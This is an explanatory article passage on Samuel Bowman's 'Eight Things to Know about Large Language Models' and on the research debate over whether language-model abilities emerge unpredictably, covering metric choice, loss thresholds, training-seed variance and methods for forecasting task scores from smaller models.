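# Bowman's "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" and the dispute over unpredictable emergence

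## Bowman's eight claims and his case that abilities arrive unpredictably

"Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" is a short survey paper that Samuel R. Bowman, a specialist in language technology, posted online on April 2, 2023. A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Bowman set out eight points about these models that he thought newcomers were likely to miss. One was that important abilities appear unpredictably as developers build larger models. By the end of that month, other researchers were disputing this claim, arguing that the most striking evidence for it resulted from how people had scored the tests.

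Bowman was then an associate professor of data science, linguistics and computer science at New York University, on sabbatical at Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, as The Next Platform (2023) reported. On his university page, he described his work at Anthropic as alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and evaluation, and announced a new AI safety research group at the university. He has since become an alignment research lead at Anthropic, according to the research organization FAR.AI's profile *Samuel Bowman*.

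Bowman wrote for people outside the field. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and journalists, lawmakers, advocates and academics from other disciplines were trying to catch up. James Grimmelmann called the paper "an ideal field guide" when he reviewed it for legal scholars in Jotwell that June.

The paper takes all its evidence from other researchers' published work and reports no experiments of its own, so judging any one claim requires going back to their measurements. On his blog, Bowman asked readers to cite those researchers instead of him when in doubt. He expected many of the people who build and test language models to find the eight claims obvious, though he granted that some were controversial. Near the end of the paper, he warned that surprising claims about these models often come from "messy, fallible science". The journal *Critical AI* published the paper in 2024. The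 preprint, the version Grimmelmann reviewed, predates the main criticism of the claim about unpredictability by almost four weeks and so contains no reply to it.

### The eight claims

1. Language models get more capable in a predictable way as developers spend more on them, even when nobody has a new idea about how to design them.
2. Particular important behaviors nevertheless emerge unpredictably as a byproduct of that spending.
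3. Models often appear to learn and use representations of the outside world, for instance when they make valid moves in a board game that they know only from text.
4. Nobody has a reliable technique for steering what a model does, and the methods in use in 2026 are still imperfect.
5. Experts cannot yet interpret a model's inner workings; in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was still reporting that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.
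6. Human performance on a task sets no upper limit on a model's performance, which 2026 has confirmed, with AI systems proving mathematical conjectures that had defeated people for decades.
7. A model need not express the values of its creators, or the values in the web text it learned from.
8. Brief interactions with a model often mislead, because a failure may vanish when the user rewords the request and a success may rest on a memorized answer.

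Grimmelmann described the opening two as "an unsettling matched pair". Claim 2 makes sense only against claim 1, which has a precise technical meaning.

### Claim 1: a number that developers can forecast

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly the model makes these predictions on text it has not seen. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the right answer:

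loss = −ln *p*

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if the probability was one quarter. Researchers average this loss over all the tokens in a test text, and a lower average means better predictions.

The average falls along a regular curve as scale grows. Scale here means the size of a training run, which researchers measure in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), in training data or in computation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller models, that predicts a quantity such as pretraining loss for larger ones. For GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023, OpenAI used the form

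*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the computation that goes into training, *b* is a negative number, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, since nobody can predict every word of a text. Suppose *b* were −0.05. Ten times the computation would then multiply the removable part of the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Cheap training runs are enough to estimate *a*, *b* and *c*, and the formula then gives the loss to expect from an expensive run.

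OpenAI fitted its formula to models that had used at most 0.01% of GPT-4's computation. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from that run, and the forecast was very close. Bowman reprinted the chart of this result, which covers a ten-billion-fold range of computation.

Bowman argued that such forecasts matter for investment because a team that can forecast the loss can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will produce something valuable. He pointed to three OpenAI models of nearly the same design. The original GPT could label simple texts but could not generally write coherent ones, GPT-2 wrote reasonably well, and GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as training the original.

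Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, object to the field's emphasis on model size. Google's models grew from 340 million parameters (BERT, 2018) to 540 billion (PaLM, 2022), but many of the best-known models grew in both parameters and training data, so nobody knows which contributed more to the gains. This is a fair criticism of the explanation for the gains, but it weakens the forecast less, because a fitted curve can correctly predict the next model's performance without showing which factor mattered, as long as the developer keeps using the same methods.

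### Claim 2: the mystery box

Bowman accepted that a model with a lower loss tends to be more useful on average across many practical tasks. His second claim is that specific abilities are still hard to predict. A developer may know quite exactly how much better the next model will be at predicting tokens, but not whether it will write a working program or add three-digit numbers. Bowman wrote that one model often fails consistently at a task, and that a successor built by the same methods, but with five to ten times the scale, then does it well. A laboratory that trains a larger model than anyone has trained before is therefore "buying a mystery box". It has good reason to expect valuable new capabilities, but few grounds for predicting which ones will appear or what precautions they will require.

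Bowman wrote in the abstract that "many important LLM behaviors" emerge unpredictably, but in the heading of the relevant section he wrote that "specific important behaviors" tend to do so. Checking the first version would require counting behaviors and deciding how many count as "many". The second version is about the level of detail at which prediction fails, and it could be true even if most tasks improved smoothly. Bowman didn't mention suddenness in either version, although much of the evidence he cited consists of sudden jumps.

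That evidence consists of curves of task scores against scale, abilities people found in GPT-3 after it was finished, and a forecasting contest.

#### Task curves

The best-known curves come from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", which gave the field its usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against scale for several families of models. On many tasks, accuracy stayed at or near random guessing across several sizes and then rose steeply. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

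This property is sharpness, meaning that a score stays near chance and then rises steeply over a small range of scale. The addition figures illustrate both sharpness and a weakness in the evidence. The score rises from 8% to 80% over a thirteenfold increase in parameters, with no model in between, so the figures cannot show where the rise began or how steep it was.

Bowman's wider evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, and on most of them performance improved predictably and smoothly as models grew. Bowman reproduced a chart of 202 of the tasks. Scores rose with scale overall, but on individual tasks they could rise gradually or abruptly, stay flat, fall or fluctuate. According to his profile, *Samuel Bowman*, he had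 helped run a competition in 2022 for tasks on which larger models do worse, and its organizers confirmed 11 such tasks from 99 submissions.

His argument from BIG-Bench therefore rests on the variety of curves as much as on sudden jumps. Someone who has seen only small models attempt a new task does not know which of the five shapes its curve will take. This differs from the claim that abilities appear abruptly, and it would hold even if every abrupt curve turned out to be gradual. But part of the variety is probably noise. On a task with 50 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score about seven points too high or too low by chance, which is enough to make a steady trend look erratic. Quanta's description of most tasks as smooth is also hard to reconcile with "many" in Bowman's abstract, though it is consistent with "specific" in his heading.

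#### Few-shot learning and chain-of-thought reasoning

According to Bowman, two behaviors set GPT-3 apart as the first modern language model. One is few-shot learning, in which the model does a new task after seeing a handful of worked examples of the same kind in the prompt, with no further training. The other is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and does better as a result. OpenAI appears to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could do few-shot learning on practical tasks. People discovered chain-of-thought reasoning several months after the model had gone into wide public use.

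When Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 on one set of them rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. They used the same model both times and changed only the elicitation, meaning the prompt, tools or extra training that people use to make a model show what it can do.

In Bowman's case here, people discover an ability only after a model is trained or released, because nobody had tested for it in the right way. This is strong evidence that developers can be ignorant of what they have built. Bowman wrote that no known evaluation could rule out further surprises of this sort. The case is much weaker evidence about scale, because it involves a single model and no comparison between sizes.

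#### The forecasting contest

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organized a forecasting contest with a cash incentive. Experienced forecasters with access to experts predicted the best score that any language model would reach in each of the following four years on two tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

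The forecasters underestimated progress on both benchmarks. Their consensus forecast for mid-2022 was 12.7% on MATH, but the best model reached 50.3%, more than they had expected for 2024. On MMLU they forecast 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. In early 2023, GPT-4's MMLU score passed their forecast for 2025.

Bowman reasonably took this as a warning that progress may again be faster than experts think. But the contest bears on claim 2 less directly than it first appears to. For a laboratory about to train a larger model, an ability is unpredictable if results from smaller models don't show when, or whether, the larger one will have it. The forecasters also had to guess what companies would choose to build and what new techniques would come along. The record score on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva answered each problem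 many times, and Google's researchers took the most common answer. A forecaster who knew exactly how scores change with scale could still have missed that result. The contest also covered only two tests and, when Bowman wrote, less than two years.

### Three properties that come apart

Discussions of emergence often mention sharpness, unpredictability and late discovery together, and it is easy to treat one as implying another. Wei and colleagues did this when they defined emergent abilities as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and "thus" impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. The conclusion follows only if one extrapolates the same flat score. Another measurement of the same small models might show progress that the score misses.

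A change can be both sharp and predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. Similarly, a task score could jump at a scale that developers had predicted. Critics of claim 2 go further and argue that many of the jumps result from the choice of metric, the rule for turning a model's outputs into a score.

A score can also be unpredictable without changing sharply. If accuracy rises gently over several model sizes and then gradually levels off or declines, an extrapolation from the smaller models will still be wrong.

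Late discovery is even more separate. A laboratory that could perfectly forecast every score in its test suite would still miss an ability that appears only with a prompt nobody on its staff had thought to try, such as "think step by step". An ability can also rise steeply and be noticed at once. GPT-3 was far better at three-digit addition than the smaller models, and OpenAI saw this right away because arithmetic was among the tests it ran on the new model.

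The three kinds of evidence are therefore open to different objections. A better metric might smooth out a task curve, but it cannot change when people discovered chain-of-thought reasoning or how wrong the 2021 forecasts were. Nor do the abilities discovered late in GPT-3 answer objections to a disputed task curve. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, separated these issues more than the 2022 paper had. He gave several reasons for interest in emergent abilities, including that scaling curves from smaller models do not easily predict them, that the people who train a model never specify them, and that nobody has tested every possible task.

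### Other meanings of "emergence"

Krakauer and colleagues say that most researchers who call language models' abilities "emergent" have something like Wei's definition in mind. They base this on the roughly 100 papers covered by a 2025 survey with a title similar to that of Wei's paper, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The survey also records a much looser usage, in which every capability that a model picks up implicitly from predicting the next token counts as emergent. Nearly everything a language model does is emergent in that sense, so calling an ability emergent doesn't indicate whether it could have been predicted.

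Rogers, in *A sanity check on emergent properties*, considers a stricter meaning of emergence, in which a model generalizes beyond its training data to do something it was not explicitly trained to do. She argues that nobody has shown that language models have such properties, and that the field does not yet have a method for showing it. The difficulty is that the test material, or something close to it, may already be in the training text. Rogers and Luccioni cite a public index of such contamination with 375 entries, and a study in which GPT models scored higher on older benchmarks than on new ones. Grimmelmann reports in his review that GPT-4 could solve coding-competition problems that had appeared online before its training data ended, but not problems from a week later.

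Claim 2 does not depend on generalization in this sense. An ability that the model learned quite directly from its training text can still surprise a developer, especially when the text is too large for anyone to read, and the practical consequences would be much the same.

In complexity science, "emergence" has an older and more technical meaning, which goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson. He argued in 1972 that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that studying the parts alone does not explain them. Krakauer and colleagues, all from the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems, say a system has emergent properties when a much shorter description, in terms of new large-scale variables, predicts its behavior without reference to the fine detail. For example, an engineer can predict how water moves from its mass and pressure without knowing the position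 of every molecule. Emergence in this sense does not have to be abrupt. To show it in a language model, researchers would have to find new and simpler representations inside the network that account for its success at a task. A steep curve of test scores is not evidence of such representations, and Krakauer and colleagues think "learning" is an adequate word for most of what the literature on language models calls emergence.

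## How the choice of metric can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), three computer scientists at Stanford University, offered another explanation for the abrupt task curves. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that the researchers' choice of metric can make a family of models' scores stay near zero and then shoot up, even when the models are getting steadily better at the task. They disputed claims of emergence in four earlier papers, including the BIG-Bench paper and the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They did not cite Bowman, although he had relied on some of the same evidence.

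The BIG-Bench researchers noticed that accuracy on a task could jump while the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly, and suggested that the choice of metric might partly explain the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues later expressed this idea as a formula and tested it.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument starts with a scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls as a power of its number of parameters, *N*:

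loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so larger models have a lower loss. Unlike OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, this one lets the loss approach zero, which is reasonable for arithmetic, where only one answer is right. The argument only requires the loss to fall smoothly and predictably, not to follow this exact curve.

Because the loss on a token is −ln *p*, the model's chance of getting a single token right is

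*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*)

which climbs gradually toward 1 as *N* grows. Now suppose that the answer to a question is *L* tokens long, and that a grader gives a point only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right does not depend on the others, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

The grader could instead count the wrong tokens in each answer:

expected wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

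This count falls in direct proportion as *p* rises, but accuracy does not rise in proportion. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give these results:

| Chance of getting one token right (*p*) | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer | Chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 | under 0.1% |
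| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 | under 0.1% |

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model eliminates two of its five errors, but its accuracy rises by less than three points. When *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, it eliminates less than one error, but its accuracy rises by 55 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the smaller models had learned almost nothing.

Small tests make this worse. A model with *p* = 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. A test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one correct answer. Researchers also often have only a few large models to test, so the steep part of a curve may fall between two data points.

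In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single letter and *p*^*L* is then just *p*. The usual metric gives a point if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. A continuous metric, which gives credit for partial progress, barely changes. For example, the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, would fall from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better). But the average score on a whole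 test jumps only if the model starts to favor the right option on many questions at about the same scale, which is less likely when a test mixes easy and hard questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it on the grounds that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption matters because it produces much of the sharpness. If errors cluster, as when a forgotten carry makes several digits wrong, accuracy will be higher than *p*^*L*. In the extreme case where a model gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, *p* = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 50% instead of 0.1%, and the jump disappears.

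### The three tests

#### Arithmetic in GPT-3

In March 2023 OpenAI offered the public four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When only exact answers counted as correct, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased.

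They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the right answer. The curves became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *p*^*L* implies.

This is good evidence that GPT-3's arithmetic ability did not appear suddenly, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, and the researchers did not try to forecast its score from the other three.

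#### BIG-Bench

The outputs of most other model families were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench scores. They reasoned that if an ability appears suddenly, the jump should show up under any reasonable metric. To find possible jumps, they divided the range of a family's scores by the typical step from one model size to the next (the root median square of the steps). Scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 25 have a typical step of 1 and give a value of 23, while evenly spaced scores of 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 give a value of 4.

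At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei annotated by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was the multiple-choice metric described above, and the other was exact string match, which gives a point only if the whole output matches the target.

BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the researchers take the lack of jumps under other metrics as support for their explanation. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if BIG-Bench mostly used those two metrics. The researchers also warn that some jumps may be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance.

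BIG-Bench includes the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores jumped, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute this last result. They point out that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 when the squared errors are summed over the four options. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75 without being any better at identifying the right answer, so only a score below 0.75 indicates any knowledge.

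Du and colleagues calculated the Brier scores equivalent to guessing on four LaMDA tasks and concluded that only the largest model had beaten them. If so, the smaller models really were at chance. The calculation assumes that the original researchers divided the Brier score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the size of the scores, so it does not settle the matter for LaMDA. But they are right that a smooth curve on a continuous metric may reflect something other than progress at the task.

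#### Jumps made on purpose

For the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt improvement. Simple image classifiers got steadily better at recognizing handwritten digits as the networks grew. When they gave credit only for classifying a whole set of digits correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result on handwritten characters with transformers, the type of network behind language models. They also produced a jump in networks that compress and reconstruct photographs by counting only reconstructions with error below a chosen cutoff.

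These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they cannot establish that metrics produced all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim this, and they write that nothing in their paper should be read as saying that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They conclude that the abilities claimed in the earlier papers are likely a mirage.

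Schaeffer and colleagues also became more cautious between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote in the main figure's caption that researchers' choice of metrics creates emergent abilities. In the version they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they changed this to say that the choice of metrics can explain them. Koyejo was milder still, telling Quanta Magazine that bold claims about emergence result as much from researchers' choice of measurement as from the models' behavior.

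### Is partial credit relevant?

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under another metric, but he still thinks they matter, because for many tasks people want the exact answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, the model should answer 38. He grants that 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but considers partial credit unhelpful here and any rule for assigning it arbitrary. Under token edit distance, for example, 37 and 98 are both one error away from 38 if each digit is a token.

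His point is stronger for longer tasks. Windows on Theory notes that one wrong step can ruin the result of a long chain of reasoning. People may also not know how to break a task into steps until someone has solved it. So even a perfect forecast of the loss might not show which new tasks a model could do with ten times the training computation.

But this is a defense of sharpness, and a sharp score can still be predictable. If *p*^*L* described a task well, a laboratory could measure *p* in its small models, extrapolate it and calculate when accuracy would rise sharply. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it made such forecasts possible, but when he replied to the critics, he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. He and his colleagues had found that the loss on correct answers improved in small models whose task scores were near chance, but they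 could not use this to make a forecast.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine. She said the Stanford paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. This is a little unfair about which metrics, since the formula implies that exact-match scores on long answers will appear to rise sharply. She is right about when, because the Stanford researchers explained curves that others had already published and did not forecast a new one. In 2024 the same group worked on forecasting multiple-choice scores.

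### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, disagreed, telling Quanta Magazine that the literature still contained jumps when researchers used continuous metrics or looked at single-step predictions. Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task involving transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Later experiments support Tamkin, though most used small models or simple tasks.

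#### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University compared task scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, and used the same mixture of text and essentially the same design for all the models. On 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

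On eight of the 12 sets, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam test, and sets of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. For the two exam tests, the researchers also measured the probability assigned to the right answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained on both metrics. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only toward the guessing level of 0.75.

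This result is better evidence that emergence is unpredictable than that it is sharp, because the scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. A laboratory whose models all had a higher loss would have seen no sign of progress on MMLU, even with a continuous metric. Once someone has found the threshold, though, a scaling law can indicate how large a model must be to cross it. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and tokenizer.

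The threshold on MMLU may also come from the test's format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores jump once a model learns the multiple-choice format, so small models may have knowledge that they cannot yet express. The format would not explain the threshold on the word problems, which have no options to choose from. But Du and colleagues counted only exact answers as correct on those problems, so the argument about metrics still applies.

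#### Luck in training

Zhao and colleagues studied how chance affects a model's performance. A model starts training with random parameter values and usually sees its data in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the random seed. Charts of performance against scale usually include only one training run per size, so they don't show how much results vary between seeds. To measure this variation, the team trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

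At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether they could handle the longer numbers. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a chart with one run per size will show a jump wherever a failed run is followed by a successful one at the next size. The same task could therefore produce a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the random seed. The two clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous metric based on the highest loss on any token in the answer.

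They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models. Because hundreds of full training runs would have cost too much, they randomized part of the final layers and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, and the rest scored about 25% or more. The distribution of loss on the answers across runs also had more than one peak, and the probability of this happening by chance was below one in a thousand in a statistical test. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher.

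A better metric can't remove this kind of unpredictability. If 60% of runs at a given size succeed, a developer can forecast only a 60% chance of success for the next run. It's less clear how often this matters for the largest models, because the evidence comes from simple tasks and partly retrained networks. Zhao and colleagues also overstate their support from the Stanford paper, which they cite as showing that 8% of BIG-Bench's abrupt improvements remain emergent. The Stanford paper reports that 92% of these improvements appeared under two particular metrics, which doesn't imply that the other 8% would still appear under a different metric.

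#### A jump in the probability of one token

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of open models that had gone through ordinary pretraining, with copies saved at many points along the way. They looked at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model reads a sequence of numbers, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next number.

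The answer is a single token, so the *p*^*L* effect cannot arise, and the researchers measured that token's probability directly. The probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied with the seed, but larger models made the jump earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did.

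The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the improvement. So the jump reflected a real change inside the model. But it happened during training, on an elementary task, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The researchers leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise the same way.

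There is also some evidence that seeds usually matter less than these experiments suggest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across training runs, although some runs differed substantially. A forecast based on one run per size might be about right in most cases and badly wrong in a few, and the developer could not tell which from a single run at each size.

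## Forecasting task scores from smaller models

Researchers can often fit a smooth curve to the scores of a series of models after training them all, but they could not necessarily have predicted the last score from the earlier ones. Several formulas may fit the smaller models equally well but predict different scores for the largest. To test a forecast, researchers fit a formula to the smaller models only, then compare its prediction with the larger model's score. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss passed this test. Task scores are harder to predict, partly because of how graders calculate them.

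### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of the difficulty to the wrong answers. The group included all three authors of the 2023 paper on metrics. They ran five families of open models, including copies saved partway through training, on twelve sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they followed the score through three stages:

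1. The log-probability of the right answer, out of everything the model could have written. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. The right answer's share among the choices offered, which is its probability divided by the total probability of all the options.
3. Accuracy, which is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

They then calculated how closely each quantity correlated with the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation for log-probability was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. The share among the choices passed that level on only 40% of the questions, and accuracy on even fewer. On the other benchmarks, the quantities ranked in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons.

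The share of correct answers is less predictable because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the right answer to a four-option question. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it chooses that option instead.

A larger model can even do worse on a question than a smaller one while its loss on the right answer is lower. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the strongest wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 10% and 15%. The right answer has become five times as likely, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation grows.

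Switching to the Brier score, the continuous metric that had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, left the correlations about as weak as before. Researchers calculate the Brier score from the shares, and most of the predictability has already been lost by that step. This qualifies the earlier argument, because a continuous metric can remove a jump from a chart without making the next model's score any easier to forecast.

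However, the 2024 paper measures correlations on single questions, not the errors of actual forecasts. An average over a thousand questions can change steadily even when the scores on many of them do not. The researchers reply that shifts in probability among wrong options don't simply cancel out, because a shift affects the score only when a wrong option overtakes the right answer or falls behind it. They did not measure how much error this leaves in the average. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question but leave open whether this would work, since those probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude even when the right answer's probability is the same.

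### How many tasks follow a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task performance relates to pretraining loss. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly along a simple curve. On the other 28, scores changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, stayed flat before rising steeply, or fell as models improved.

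Details of the experiment could also change the trend. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code. They also found that three of the ten tasks used by two research groups showed different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the study that offered fewer answer choices and rose steadily in the other.

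The 39% figure describes only the tasks studied. Lourie and colleagues warn that their data came from only two projects, which may share biases, and that better measurement and fitting techniques could overcome the difficulties. Some trends may also be missing because the range of models was too narrow. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study for this reason, and a clearer trend in the study with a wider range. But the figure may also overstate how well scores can be forecast, because it counts curves that fit well after the fact.

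Later work supports some of this optimism about technique. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. They found an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could not find a reliable one with 4 or 16. They still regard task scores as irregular and warn that small errors compound over long extrapolations.

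Averaging over tasks also helps. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained in several ways, fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted each model's mean accuracy on five tasks against its loss. This is encouraging for forecasting a model's overall performance, which Bowman already thought predictable. It helps less with forecasting a specific ability, and the researchers drew the curve after training the models.

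### Forecasting directly from computation

Many forecasts take two steps, first from computation to a loss and then from the loss to a task score. In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed going straight from computation to accuracy. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, their formula is

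−ln *Q* = *k*/*C*^*α*

where *Q* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in training, and *k* and *α* are positive numbers that the researchers fit separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0.

This formula can produce what looks like a sudden jump. If *α* is 0.3 and one model scores 20%, the formula gives scores of 0.2%, 4%, 20%, 45% and 67% as computation grows tenfold at each step. Two fitted numbers describe the whole series, including the early models that seem to learn almost nothing.

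The team at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They measured computation in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a training run performs. After fitting the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, they forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The mean error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In their comparison, two-step methods had about three times the error of the direct formula, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

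Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. So at least some task scores were already predictable when Bowman wrote his paper.

A 6.7-fold increase is within the five- to tenfold range Bowman had in mind. But the Apple team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their results therefore do not cover the case that worried him most, in which every smaller model fails.

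### When every small model fails

According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most forecasting methods need either a family of models at several sizes or scores clearly above chance. Scores near zero fit a curve that stays flat about as well as one that is about to rise sharply.

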